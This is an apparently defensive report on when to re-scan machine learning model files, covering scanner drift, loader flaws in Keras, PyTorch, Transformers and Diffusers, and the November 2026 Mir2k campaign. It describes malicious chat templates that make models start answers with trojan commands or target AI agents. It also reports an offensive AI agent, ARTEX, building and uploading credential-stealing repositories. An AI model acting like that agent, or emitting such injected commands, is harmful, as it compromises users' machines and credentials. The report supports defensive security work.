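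Delays were shorter in 2025. The seven records from that year in stack.watch's list appeared between three days before and nine days after the fixing release. The other 15 appeared between 17 and 21 June 2026, 107 to 441 days after the fix (median 173). This clustering suggests that someone was working through a backlog of old advisories. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) lists VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, as the assigner of that CVE number. The record appeared 135 days after version 1.0.1 fixed the flaw, although GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (2026) shows an advisory on the day of the release.

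Other databases can be quicker. Three days after version 1.0.3 was released, the security company Snyk listed a flaw fixed in that version and marked it as having no CVE (*Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package, versions [,1.0.3)*, 2026). Some changes may never get an advisory and will appear only in the changelog.

Even a promptly published vulnerability record may not make clear which verdicts it affects. For CVE-2025-71340, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52617 · Picklescan · Picklescan* (2026) describes the flaw as present "through 0.0.26" but fixed in 0.0.30, so the status of the three versions in between is uncertain. It is safer to doubt every clean verdict from versions before 0.0.30.

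### When no released version detects the problem

Re-scanning promptly after every scanner release would still have missed some malicious files. On 3 March 2026, an advisory disclosed that picklescan's denylist lacked at least seven Python standard library modules that can run commands or code. Researchers tested a malicious file with version 1.0.3, the latest at the time, and version 0.0.21, from a year earlier. Both versions reported no issues, and no version between them had blocked the modules.

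A team that had re-scanned this file with all 19 releases from 0.0.21 to 1.0.3 would have received 19 clean verdicts. The later ones would have added almost nothing to the first, because every release had the same gap. Re-scanning became useful only with version 1.0.4, which GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) lists as the fix. Until then, the team needed a different kind of protection, such as a restricted loader or a scanner that works differently. A second scanner of the same type might not have been enough, since Chhabria reports that at least three of the same modules were also missing from Fickling's list of unsafe imports until version 0.1.9.

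For the same reason, a scanner version may have no known flaws only because it is new. In January 2026, Snyk's page listed 12 high-severity vulnerabilities for picklescan 0.0.28 and none for 1.0.0. By early March, picklescan's maintainer had fixed at least five more flaws that affected 1.0.0. Researchers also continue to find new ways to evade scanners. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) made 3,000 malicious models, and the latest versions of picklescan and ModelScan flagged none of them.

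### Whether Protect AI scanned older files again

Commercial scanners can change well before their users notice, because the company updates the rules on its own servers. Protect AI runs huntr, a bug bounty programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In October 2024 it opened a section of the programme for flaws in model files. By April 2025 it had received more than 200 reports, used them to improve Guardian, and added the four detection modules mentioned earlier. These modules cover unsafe archives, code in Joblib files (a format related to pickle), backdoors built into the structure of TensorFlow models, and llamafiles, which combine a model and the program that runs it in one file.

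Protect AI writes that these improvements are "automatically applied to the model scans on Hugging Face", but does not say whether Guardian also re-scanned older models or used the new rules only on models uploaded from then on. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million unique model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. The number of unique versions does not show whether Guardian re-scanned any of them, because each version is counted once however often it is scanned.

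Protect AI's request figures also suggest that most of the results on Hugging Face are saved ones. In the 30 days before the announcement, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, about 50 for every model version it had ever scanned, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. No scanner can fetch and examine a model of several gigabytes that quickly, so nearly all of these answers must have been saved results.

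It makes sense to save results rather than scan a file again for every page view. But without evidence that Protect AI re-scanned older models, a Guardian result from October 2024 may predate all four newer modules. Protect AI's public pages show a scan date for each scanned revision, which users can at least compare with the date of a particular update.

### Upgrades that lose detections or add false alarms

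A new scanner version can also flag fewer files than the old one, sometimes on purpose. The Python package pypickle adds security checks to saving and loading pickle files. Version 2.0.1 narrowed the checks on four basic modules because they caused too many false alarms, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pypickle*. HiddenLayer loosened its pickle rules for the same reason in November 2024. Most files that change from flagged to clean after such a release are probably harmless, since the aim is to remove false alarms. But a narrower rule may miss a malicious file that the broader one happened to catch.

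Some upgrades make a scanner skip files it used to examine. According to Safety, ModelScan 0.5.1 began skipping H5 files that have no stored description of the model's structure. It gives these files no verdict, whatever the previous version reported.

A scanner can lose a detection when a library it depends on changes, even if the scanner itself does not. *PoC for Huntr Report*, by an individual researcher, describes a malicious file in the format of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. With NumPy 2.2.0 installed, ModelScan 0.8.8 reported one critical issue in the file. With NumPy 2.4.6, the same version of ModelScan crashed on the file and printed "No issues found!" in its summary. ModelScan relied on an internal NumPy function that is missing from version 2.3.0 and later. Because ModelScan sets no upper limit on the NumPy version, a standard installation at the time produced the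 faulty combination.

ModelScan did not return its exit code for a clean scan, so only a pipeline that ignores exit codes and errors would have replaced the correct warning with a false clean result. A pipeline would have caught the failure if it had kept the previous result and treated a change from flagged to incomplete as a problem.

A scanner upgrade can reverse a decision by changing the severity of a finding, even if the scanner detects the same things as before. In March 2025, HiddenLayer raised the severity of "suspicious functions" from medium to high and lowered that of "embedded payload" from medium to low. After the upgrade, an organisation that blocks models with any finding of medium severity or above would accept a file whose only finding was an embedded payload. An organisation that blocks only from high severity upwards would start to reject files with suspicious functions.

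Upgrades can add false alarms too. A denylist entry for a whole module catches more attacks than an entry for one function, but it also flags harmless uses of that module. Allowlists can become outdated when other software changes. Chhabria explains that a new version of Python or of a machine learning library can alter the instructions in saved models, so an allowlist that worked with Python 3.10 might flag harmless models saved with 3.13.

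Promptfoo repeatedly adjusted ModelAudit to avoid such mistakes, and Chhabria reports no false alarms in a final run on 100 models. But in the eBay test described earlier, ModelAudit flagged nearly all the harmless families. The two results are compatible because Promptfoo tuned ModelAudit on real Hugging Face models, while eBay's harmless files contained unusual custom code. An organisation with many custom models will probably get results closer to eBay's. It can check by testing an upgrade on files it already knows to be harmless or malicious before rolling it out.

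### Evidence from antivirus engines

Nobody has yet published a long-term study of verdict flips in model scanners. Researchers have done such studies of antivirus engines, mostly through VirusTotal, and their findings have some direct relevance because Hugging Face also uses VirusTotal.

Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, looked for lost detections. They collected 2,185 malicious files with decoy computers and sent them repeatedly to 46 engines over 135 days. Forty of the engines missed at least one file that they had detected the day before. MicroWorld-eScan did this with 2,023 files, the most of any engine. ClamAV did it with only one, but it failed to detect malware in 36% of its scans, so an engine that rarely loses detections can still miss a lot of malware.

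Gashi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. A company may delete a rule that causes false alarms, or merge many specific rules into a few general ones to speed up scanning. Both reasons apply equally to model scanners. However, VirusTotal provided only the signature-matching part of each product, so the full products might still have caught some of these files.

In a larger study, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked verdicts that changed from clean to malicious and from malicious to clean. They had 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows program files, all initially new to VirusTotal, every day for more than a year and counted 2,571,809 verdict flips. About half of the files had a clean verdict from every engine on the first day, but only 19% of those kept a clean verdict from every engine until the end.

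Zhu and colleagues then compared the update date and version number of the engine before and after each flip:

| Difference between the two scans | Share of flips |
|---|---|
| Newer update, same version number | 58.2% |
| Newer update, higher version number | 8.3% |
| Older update, or different versions with the same update date | 3.2% |
| Same update date and version number | 14.8% |
| Unknown because of missing data | 15.4% |

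About two thirds of the flips followed an engine update, and in seven out of eight of those cases the version number stayed the same. A team that waited for a new version number before re-scanning would have missed most of these changes. This is strong evidence for recording the date or version of the detection rules as well as the program version. The 3.2% probably arose because VirusTotal runs copies of an engine on several machines and doesn't update them all at once.

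More than two thirds of all flips, 1.76 million, were part of reversals in which an engine changed its verdict and soon changed it back, usually the next day. Scanning a file on three consecutive days is enough to identify a one-day reversal. Waiting for verdicts to settle did not work well, because 50 days after the first scan, engines had stopped changing their verdicts on only about 9% of the files. *Maat* (2020), another study of VirusTotal, found that almost 85% of the Android apps in its collection had at least one change of verdict between 12 and 26 April 2019.

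These rates don't transfer to model scanners. Zhu and colleagues chose files so that about half already had a malicious label, and for most files they did not know which verdict was right. Antivirus engines also change daily, and some seem to return different verdicts under identical conditions. Picklescan applies fixed rules, so it should return the same verdict under the same conditions.

For VirusTotal results on models, the way an organisation combines the engines' verdicts matters more than any single engine's change of verdict. When Zhu and colleagues treated a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it, 41.6% of the files changed status at some point during the study. When they required two engines, the share fell to 3.1%. For model files, however, the stricter rule can lead an organisation to overlook a correct warning, because only one engine might detect an attack on a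 model loader.

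## How newly found flaws in model-loading software change earlier verdicts

A newly discovered flaw in a loader casts doubt on earlier clean verdicts, even when the scanner worked as intended. The scanner may have read the whole file correctly and found only content that its developers considered harmless because the loader was supposed to refuse or ignore it. With the flaw, the loader can be made to run code from that content.

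Earlier, a verdict was written as *V*(file bytes, scanner version, detection rules, settings). Whether loading is safe depends on different things:

*L*(all files the loader reads, loader version, loading options, installed packages)

Patching the loader leaves old scan results unchanged. New detection rules improve the scanner but don't fix the loader, so a vulnerable machine remains vulnerable until its loader is patched.

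An organisation can use the scanner version to find the verdicts put in doubt by a picklescan flaw. After a loader flaw, it has to select files by format instead, because every scanner without a rule for the newly dangerous content will have passed files containing it.

Four disclosures from 2025 and 2026 show how this happens. In each case, users relied on a protection that the loader offered:

| Loader | CVE records | Protection | Affected versions | Fixed in |
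|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | Safe mode | 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | 3.9.0 |
| PyTorch | CVE-2025-32434 | Weights-only loader | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | Refusal of remote code | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the "kernels" package | 5.3.0 |
| Diffusers | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | Refusal of remote code | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

### Keras's safe mode

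A .keras file contains a configuration file that describes the model's layers, and Keras uses it to rebuild them. Safe mode, which is on by default, refuses Lambda layers that contain saved Python code. Many users trust it. In the survey for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people two examples of loading code, one with safe mode off and one with it on. 44 of them were concerned that the model could run code of its own when safe mode was off, compared with 8 when it was on.

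The researchers found that a configuration file could also name an existing Python function from outside Keras as if it were a layer. Keras would import and call the function, and safe mode did not block this because the file contained no saved code. A scanner looking for Lambda layers in such a file would have correctly found none. Keras 3.9.0, released on 5 March 2025, limits imports to a few trusted packages, most of them Keras's own.

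Sources differ on whether the flaw affects Keras 3.8.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists only earlier versions as affected, but Keras's advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces in *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*, lists 3.9 as the version that fixed it. It is safer to assume that 3.8.0 is vulnerable.

The fix was incomplete because Keras itself contains functions that an attacker can misuse. One downloads files to a chosen place on the computer, and another can turn safe mode off. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) covers the download function and lists every version from 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 as affected, including those with the first fix. Version 3.11.0 fixed that flaw.

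Digregorio and colleagues then found that Keras accepted the safe-mode option for older .h5 files but ignored it without warning. Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, declined to fix this and told them that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Users had no promise of a patch until the Keras developers replied. The developers disagreed with Google's team and extended safe mode to .h5 files in version 3.11.3.

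Some fixes never get an advisory. In January 2025 the Keras developers changed how Keras loads weights from .npz files, an alternative to .h5, because the old method could run pickled code. A researcher had reported the problem through huntr in February 2024, apparently without success. Digregorio and colleagues found the fix only by reading Keras's change history. A team that reconsiders its verdicts only when a CVE record appears would have missed this fix.

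### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's documentation described the weights-only loader as safe. Zhou and Song (2025) report in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that the loader also accepted TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program together with its weights. They used TorchScript to run commands.

A comment on a Fedora bug report, Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), instead attributes the flaw to an old tar-based format, which PyTorch can load only in the unsafe way. It says that the fix makes the weights-only loader refuse that format. The finders' account is better evidence of how the attack worked, though PyTorch may have had both problems. Either way, the list of approved functions protected users only from pickle data, but the loader also opened another format.

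vLLM, a program for running language models, had fixed an earlier flaw by switching to PyTorch's weights-only loader. According to an advisory reproduced by Corgea, that fix did not work on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. A team that installed the patched vLLM but kept an older PyTorch could still have been vulnerable.

Version 2.6.0 is no longer enough either, because PyTorch's weights-only loader had a second flaw. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that the loader did not properly check some pickle instructions and the stored description of the data, so a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. Scanners that judge a pickle file by the functions it imports are poorly suited to finding such an attack, because a file can corrupt memory without importing a dangerous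 function.

### Remote code in Transformers and Diffusers

Transformers and Diffusers both have a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. Users took this to mean that a model's repository could not run its own code on their computers.

Pluto Security found that Transformers copied every entry in a downloaded configuration file into its internal settings, including private settings that only the library was meant to change. One private setting selects the software for attention, a central calculation in language models. In the flaw described earlier, an attacker could set it to the name of another repository, and Transformers would run code from there.

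Before version 4.56.0 came out in August 2025, a scanner maker had no reason to flag this entry, which looks like an ordinary performance option.

Version 5.3.0 ignores two private settings in downloaded files and asks for consent before running attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security points out that ignoring named settings is a denylist, which works only if the developers have thought of every dangerous setting. The consent check is the stronger protection because it should still stop the download if an attacker finds another way to name a repository.

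Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, but the CVE record appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. The release notes mentioned an unspecified "security vulnerability" among routine changes. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported the details on 4 June, the day Pluto Security published them.

In Diffusers, the problem was where the check took place. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model, then used a separate step to find and run that code. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, trace all the Diffusers flaws to this separation:

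- CVE-2026-44827 arose because the two steps worked out the name of the custom code file differently. If the user had not named any custom code, the loading step turned the missing value into a file name and ran a file with that name if the repository had one. The check did not look for it.
- CVE-2026-45804 was the timing flaw described earlier. An attacker had to change the repository between two download requests, about 0.3 seconds apart in Zaban and Shani's tests.
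- CVE-2026-44513 covers three ways around the check. In one, the user takes custom code from a second repository, but Diffusers looks for it only in the first. In the other two, the user loads a model from a local folder, so there is no download and no check.

The local-folder cases matter to organisations that download models once, scan them and keep an internal copy. They may have believed that trust_remote_code still protected people who loaded the copy, but the check never ran. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code, which covers all of these routes.

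Zaban and Shani also found a related timing flaw in Transformers. After a user agrees to run a repository's code, Transformers may fetch a newer version than the one the user reviewed. It prints a warning but still runs the code. Users can avoid this by requesting a fixed revision of the code.

### What Hugging Face's scanners detected

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether Hugging Face's scanners could detect attacks on six flaws that they had found, three in Keras and three in Skops. They uploaded one malicious file for each, without disguising it, several weeks after the flaws became public. Picklescan returned "not a pickle" for all six and ClamAV reported no issue in any of them. The results from the two specialised scanners were mixed:

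| Malicious file | What the loader got wrong | Guardian | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .keras | Imported functions from outside Keras (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| .keras | Let a Lambda layer call Keras's own functions | Suspicious | Queued | None |
| .h5 | Ignored safe mode | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .skops | Did not check which part of an object the file used | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
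| .skops | Checked one function name but used another | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file named .skops | Switched to pickle without warning | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

No scanner supported the two true .skops files described earlier, but Skops had fixed both flaws in version 0.12.0, so users who had upgraded were protected. Skops fixed the last flaw in the table in version 0.13.0.

The file for CVE-2025-1550 is the best evidence of how new rules change verdicts. Guardian flagged it under a rule against layers from outside Keras. Digregorio and colleagues expected this because, after the CVE record appeared, Hugging Face had announced new Guardian rules and named this flaw as an example. But they ran their tests several weeks after the disclosures, so they did not see the verdict change from clean to flagged.

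Protect AI, which makes Guardian, gives a different order of events. It had received a report of the flaw through huntr, and says Guardian alerted Hugging Face users to affected models before the public disclosure. Both accounts can be true if the rule came before the announcement. To decide which old Guardian verdicts on .keras files are stale, an organisation therefore needs the date the rule took effect, not the date of the CVE record. Neither account gives that date.

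JFrog's scanner still found no issue in the same file weeks after the disclosure, so someone who re-scanned with it alone would have received a second clean verdict and perhaps felt reassured. Finding a flaw does not guarantee good detection. A JFrog researcher had independently reported the misuse of Keras's download function, yet JFrog's scanner never reached a verdict on the file that used Keras's own functions.

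Guardian flagged that file, but only under its general rule for Lambda layers, which also produced the false alarm mentioned earlier. JFrog went further and labelled harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe". A re-scan with rules this broad will flag many harmless models, and someone will have to check each one.

### Whether patching makes a re-scan unnecessary

Since the fault lies in the loader, it is reasonable to think that patching the loader is enough. The argument has four premises:

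1. A file that exploits the flaw can do harm only if a vulnerable loader opens it.
2. The patch fully closes the flaw.
3. Every machine that will ever load the file has the patch.
4. Nobody needs to know whether a malicious file arrived before the patch.

If all four premises are true, re-scanning for this flaw is pointless. The first premise is nearly always true if "loader" includes every program involved. In the vLLM case, the vulnerable program was PyTorch, so patching vLLM alone did not help.

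Patches for model-loading software have a poor record of fixing flaws completely. Keras's first fix could be bypassed, and PyTorch's weights-only loader needed another fix within a year. Scanning can sometimes make up for an incomplete patch. Guardian's broad rule against Lambda layers flagged a file that would have got past the protections in Keras 3.9.0, but a rule that broad also raises false alarms.

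The third premise often fails because people upgrade slowly. Nearly three months after the Transformers fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week, according to Pluto Security. Most installations of vulnerable versions probably could not be attacked through this flaw, because exploiting it also required the kernels package. People downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times before the fix, but kernels only about 1.7 million times in the same period.

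Keras users are also slow to upgrade. In the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out, it was the most downloaded version, but two versions from 2023 came next with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. The databases list only versions from 3.0.0 onwards as affected by CVE-2025-1550, so these downloads don't show exposure to that flaw. Software suppliers can be slow too. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, which are packaged in two releases of the Debian operating system, as vulnerable to the second weights-only flaw.

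Developers can block one program from running with an old version of another. Hugging Face did this with Cyrilvallez's change to Transformers, *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*. Such a check helps only users who upgrade Transformers, and it has to cover every place where the program loads a file. OSV's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe torch.load() in Trainer Checkpoint Loading in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes one place where Transformers loaded a file without restricting PyTorch to weights only. The omission matters only with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, which do not apply that restriction by default.

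An organisation that has patched all its own machines may still pass model files to customers, partners or the public, whose loaders it can't patch. If it tells them that a file passed a scan, they may rely on a verdict from before anyone knew about the flaw.

The vulnerable code in Transformers was available for 187 days before the fix. Anyone who loaded a malicious model on a vulnerable machine then may have had passwords or cloud credentials stolen, and upgrading does not undo that. Pluto Security therefore advises users to upgrade and also to search their saved configuration files for the private setting. This search amounts to a re-scan with a single rule, and it takes little compute because configuration files are small.

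A match is a reason to find out which machines loaded the model, and with which version of Transformers and which packages. The file alone doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because someone may have since deleted or replaced the file.

The Diffusers timing flaw is harder to investigate. An attacker could briefly change a popular repository so that some users download malicious code, then restore the original. A later scan of the repository would find nothing wrong. The malicious code would remain only in the victims' downloaded copies, so those are the files to scan.

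It is not known how often a re-scan would find a real attack. OpenCVE's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025) records no exploitation of the Keras flaw, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because organisations that don't look for attacks can't report them. Protect AI's alerts show that Guardian found affected models on Hugging Face, but the company does not say whether attackers or researchers made them. Most re-scans after a loader disclosure will probably find no attack. They are still worthwhile when they take little effort, or when a machine with valuable credentials has loaded models from strangers.

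These objections don't justify re-scanning before patching. A patch protects against malicious files that the organisation has not yet downloaded and against files that no scanner can recognise. Re-scanning finds a malicious file only if the scanner has a rule for it, as the two .skops files show. Unpatched machines also stay vulnerable while the scan runs.

A patch may also be available long before anyone outside the project knows what to scan for. Teams that installed Transformers 5.3.0 on release were protected 81 days before the CVE record appeared. For the Diffusers timing flaw, GCVE's *Diffusers* (2026) dates the record to 15 July 2026, 76 days after the release date Zaban and Shani give for the patched version, 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani say the CVE was published on 20 May, which is still 20 days after the patch.

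An organisation can reasonably skip the re-scan if it can show that the premises hold in its case. For example, upgrading Transformers is enough if the organisation never installed the kernels package and does not pass models on. Few organisations can show this without good records of what they have installed and loaded.

### Choosing a response

If a loader can't open an old format safely, banning the format can be better protection than a patch or a re-scan, because it removes the danger without any need to recognise individual attacks. PyTorch's developers did this when they made the weights-only loader refuse tar files. A ban creates more work when many useful models are in that format, because someone has to convert them first.

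The right combination depends on what has been disclosed:

| Disclosure | Patch | New rules | Re-scan | Format ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader flaw that a scanner can detect, such as CVE-2025-1550 | Immediately | Install them and test them on a known example | All files in the affected format, once the rules work | Only on machines that cannot take the patch |
| Loader flaw that no scanner covers, such as those in Skops | Immediately | Ask the scanner's maker for them | Wait until rules exist | For files from outside, if some machines remain unpatched |
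| Old format that avoids the loader's protection, such as .h5 in Keras | Immediately | Flag the format itself | To find remaining files | Yes, after converting models still in use |
| Dangerous configuration entry, as in Transformers | Immediately | Flag the entry | Saved configuration files | No, since most models need a configuration file |
| Change between check and load, as in Diffusers | Immediately | Flag unexpected code files | Downloaded copies, not just the hub's current files | No |
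| Loader flaw with no patch yet | As soon as one exists | Install any that exist | If rules exist | Yes, or load the format only in isolation |
| Flaw in the scanner only, such as those in picklescan | Upgrade the scanner, since patching the loader does not help | Often part of the upgrade | Files with verdicts from the affected versions | Only for formats that the scanner still cannot read |

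## How changes to models and inventories leave files unscanned

Scanner upgrades and loader flaws cast doubt on existing verdicts. Other files have no verdict, either because a model change has just created them or because nobody knew they existed until the inventory changed. The inventory is the record of which model files an organisation holds, where they are and what uses them.

Any change to a model, however small, creates bytes that no scanner has examined, so earlier verdicts do not apply. Changes to the inventory usually involve bytes that already existed, so a newly found file may already have a verdict. An organisation that stores verdicts by content hash can check by computing the file's hash.

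| Event | Kind of change | Effect on existing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads new weights | Model | The old verdict still applies to the old file, and the new file has none |
| The publisher edits a template or code file | Model | Verdicts on the other files still apply, but the model as a whole has no clean verdict |
| Someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further) | Model | Verdicts carry over only to files copied without changes |
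| Someone converts the model to another format | Model | No verdict carries over to the converted file |
| Someone makes a quantised copy, with fewer bits per weight | Model | No verdict carries over to the copy |
| An employee downloads a model, perhaps from a mirror | Inventory | A verdict applies if the hash is already on record |
| Someone finds a forgotten cache or storage folder | Inventory | Files with known hashes have verdicts, often stale ones, and the rest have none |

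A forgotten cache of model files becomes riskier over time. After a scanner upgrade, an organisation can re-scan only the files it knows about, so the cache is left out of every re-scan until someone finds it.

Fine-tuned and quantised copies often come from someone other than the original developer, so a clean scan of the original is little evidence that the copies are safe. KIberblick advises users to check who published a quantised copy, how long the account has been active, and whether the publisher explains how they made the file. Download counts and likes don't provide this information.

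### The Mir2k campaign of November 2026

In November 2026, an attacker altered two models on Hugging Face after people had begun to download them. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected to come out soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models in GGUF format, which Mir2k uploaded on 22 and 24 November.

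In both files, the Windows trojan described earlier came after the last tensor, but the chat templates were still harmless. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k replaced the templates in both files on 26 November, then again about nine hours later. The new templates made the model begin every answer with the command for extracting the trojan. The first version worked only if the model was in one particular folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile. Once running, the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch the screen and webcam.

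Düzgün scanned all of Hugging Face's public model repositories on the same day. Of the 3.27 million, 226,310 held GGUF files, with a total of 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious repositories. Two were Mir2k's, and the other three, whose templates targeted AI agents, came from an account called timdedid.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 of Mir2k's models. The "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is based on Hugging Face's download count, which doesn't measure how many people downloaded the models. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

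What a scan could have shown depended on the date and on what the scanner checked:

| Date | State of Mir2k's files | Check of the template | Check for bytes after the last tensor | Antivirus and pickle scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 November | Trojan present, template harmless | Nothing to find | Would flag the files | Probably no alert |
| 26 and 27 November | Trojan present, template malicious | Would flag the files | Would flag the files | No alert |
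| From 28 or 29 November | Repositories disabled, downloaded copies remain | Would flag only copies with a new template | Would flag every copy | Probably no alert on the copies |

The check for extra bytes is simple because it doesn't need to recognise malware. A GGUF file's header and tensor table state where the weights begin and where the last tensor ends, so the scanner only has to compare that with the file's size:

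*unread bytes* = *file size* − (*start of weights* + *end of last tensor*, counted from that start)

A few bytes of padding are normal, but Mir2k's trojan was 11.47 MB before compression. One file contained it uncompressed, followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The other contained a compressed copy, and compression had removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. The size comparison detects the extra data in both files.

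With that check, a single scan on the day of upload would have been enough, even though the templates changed later. An organisation that checked only templates would have correctly found nothing before 26 November and needed a second scan after the change. One that relied on antivirus and pickle scanners would have gained nothing from a second scan, since these raised no alert even on the final files. Scanning again after the new commits on 26 November was therefore useful only with a tool that examined the template or the unread bytes.

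The absence of an antivirus alert may only mean that no scan took place. Hugging Face says its antivirus check covers every file, but KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's documentation limits the check to files under 2 GB. The name of one Mir2k model indicates 9 billion weights. A file with that many weights would stay under 2 GB only if it used fewer than about 1.8 bits per weight, and most GGUF files use four or more, so the check probably never covered it.

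Rules for malicious templates could have existed well before the campaign because, according to Düzgün, the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates 16 months earlier, in July 2025. Düzgün knows of no earlier public report of a hidden program combined with a template changed days after the upload. Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, became public only on 27 November, so an organisation that adopted it then had to re-scan the GGUF files it already held. KIberblick has not tested gguf-radar and advises reading its code and running it in isolation.

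Timing also affected what Düzgün's scan could find. On 25 November, a scan of templates alone would have found timdedid's three models, published on 21 and 22 November, but not Mir2k's. The total of five malicious models, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, covers only the attacks that Düzgün scanned for, so it is not an estimate of all malicious models on Hugging Face. Ali and Case looked for a different kind of attack and found far more malicious models in a smaller collection.

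### Why a verdict has to cover the whole repository

A GGUF file holds both the template and the weights, so Mir2k's new templates changed each file's hash even though the weights stayed the same. Each of the two models had at least three hashes within five days, one for the original and one for each new template. An organisation that stored its verdicts by hash would have had no verdict on the new files, and so would have known to scan them.

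In a safetensors repository, the chat template is usually stored separately from the weights, in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja, so an attacker can edit it without changing the hash of the weights file. An organisation that checks only that hash will find a match and reuse the earlier clean verdict, although no scanner has examined the new template.

This makes GGUF safer in one respect, because changing the template changes the file's hash, so the old scan result no longer applies. It also makes re-scanning slower, because correcting a typo in a GGUF template creates a new file of perhaps several gigabytes, while the same correction in a safetensors repository creates one of a few kilobytes.

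Users of llama.cpp can avoid some of this by supplying a template they have reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends. Llama.cpp then uses that template instead of the one in the GGUF file, so later changes to the embedded template have no effect. Users then have to keep track of the reviewed template as well.

Files other than templates also matter. The malicious repositories that JFrog uncovered in November 2026 gave an attacker several ways in. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested them. The agent was ARTEX, which is designed to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

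On 24 November the agent published a fake Llama model containing code designed to steal passwords and keys. The same code was in two pickle files and in Python files that the configuration file named, and the chat template contained a separate attack. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

Up-to-date software would have blocked most of these routes. PyTorch 2.6 and later does not load the pickle files by default, and Transformers stops the template attack by rendering templates in a restricted engine, though some other software does not use one. The Python files were still dangerous to anyone who agreed to run remote code.

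Five hours later, the same account published the model mentioned earlier that had no weights. A scanner that checks only weight files could have flagged the first model's pickle files but not the second model's code. A current version of PyTorch would have refused to load those pickle files anyway. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

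The earlier definition of a clean model, a clean verdict on every file that the loader reads, can be too narrow because users sometimes run other files themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. It also included loader.py, a script that downloaded password-stealing malware on Windows. People were at risk if they ran the script or a batch file supplied with it. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face and had more than 200,000 downloads before its removal in May 2026. A scan of every file in the repository would at least have included the script.

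An organisation can define a verdict's scope by recording the name and hash of every file in one revision. When a new revision appears, the organisation compares the two lists and scans the files whose hashes are new. It can reuse the verdicts for the rest if they are still current. The configuration file needs particular attention because a small change there can make the loader use a code file that was already in the repository but previously ignored.

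### How an approved name can deliver new files

If an organisation had approved Mir2k's model on 24 November and recorded only its name, an employee who downloaded it on 27 November would have received the malicious template under the old approval. The attacker didn't need to break into anything, because publishers can change their own files.

An attacker can sometimes take over another publisher's name too. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, studied how this works on Hugging Face in *Model Namespace Reuse*. A model's name on Hugging Face combines the account name and the model name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". If the owner deletes the account, an attacker can register its name, create a model with the old model name and upload malicious files. Any program that requests the model by name will then download those files.

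Users may notice when an owner deletes an account, because requests for its models fail until someone registers the name. They are less likely to notice if the owner first transfers the models to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account, the redirection still works, but anyone can register the old name. Once an attacker registers it and uploads a model with the same title as the original, Hugging Face delivers the attacker's model instead of redirecting the request.

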